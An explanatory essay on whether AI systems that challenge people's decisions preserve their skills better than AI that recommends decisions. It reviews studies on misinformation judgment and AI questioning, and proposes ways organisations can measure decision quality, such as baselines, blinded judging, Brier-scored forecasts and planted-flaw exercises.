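Assigning an AI system to challenge decisions may plausibly preserve people's skills better than assigning it to recommend them. People keep practising when they make every decision themselves, while a system that recommends decisions lets them skip the work. But they may also grow careless if they expect a challenging system to catch their mistakes.

The closest test so far is discouraging. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people who judged whether news items were real or fake. Each person answered first, then the AI argued with those who were wrong and supported those who were right. With its help, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points. After each session, participants judged new items alone, and by the fourth week their accuracy on these was 15.3 points lower than in the first session.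 Meanwhile, 27 per cent of participants had gone from doubting the AI to feeling that it was teaching them.

This doesn't show that the challenger destroyed their skill. Nobody did the same task for a month without AI, so boredom or harder items could explain some of the decline. Before using the AI in the last session, participants were only 6.8 points less accurate than at the beginning, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger fall after each session may have come from tiredness or a brief dependence on help.

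The AI in that study argued for the right answer, which left people little to work out for themselves. Asking questions may do more for learning. In conversations about fake items, people tended to do better alone afterwards if the AI had asked guiding questions, and somewhat worse if it had played devil's advocate. These are only correlations, and very few of the conversations involved a devil's advocate. In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026), students who investigated climate change with an AI that asked questions improved their decision-making more than students who did the same work without it. However, these students were learning a new skill rather than trying to keep one they already had.

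There is no good evidence yet that an AI challenger prevents professionals from losing skill. Finding out would require randomly assigning professionals to a recommender, a challenger or no AI, then testing all three groups without AI every month or two. Any organisation can run a simpler check by having staff decide a few past cases without AI at regular intervals. The check should start before staff begin using the AI, so that later scores can be compared with a baseline.

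### Decisions with no right answer

A company that buys a competitor never learns what would have happened if it had not. It may wait five years to see how the purchase turned out, and even then the result could reflect a recession or a boom rather than the quality of the plan. It also makes too few such decisions for the luck to average out.

Researchers rate how people decide. They might count the alternatives a group considered, or have judges assess its assumptions, as Schweiger and colleagues did in a 1986 experiment. The 2026 studies of AI roles in management have no results yet. In *Beyond the Recommender*, Liu, Manson and colleagues (2026) plan to compare a recommender with a challenger on decision quality and confidence. They expect the challenger to make managers examine information more thoroughly but also to tire them. When Liu and colleagues compare AI criticism with AI counterplans,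 they will also test whether training users helps.

Process ratings can unfairly favour a challenger. A board that has to answer objections will write a longer memo that lists more risks, and judges may mistake length for quality. Before two outside judges rate the memo, the organisation should remove the challenger's objections and any mention of AI, and tell the judges what counts as a good answer, such as identifying the assumption on which the purchase depends.

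Some parts of a strategic decision have right answers. Before buying the competitor, each director can write down the chance that the competitor's largest customer will renew its contract within a year, then write down a new estimate after hearing the challenger. Suppose a director first says 90 per cent and later 60. If the customer leaves, the director's Brier score, where lower is better, improves from 0.81 to 0.36. If the customer renews, it worsens from 0.01 to 0.16. A few dozen such forecasts would begin to show whether the challenger makes directors better informed or just less confident.

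The company can also give managers an exercise with a planted flaw, such as a sales forecast that counts an expired contract, and see whether they find the flaw more often with a challenger. Replaying the company's past decisions is riskier, because the AI may have learned from news reports how they ended. The company should choose decisions whose outcomes became known only after the model's training data ends, and remove any information from after the decision from the files.
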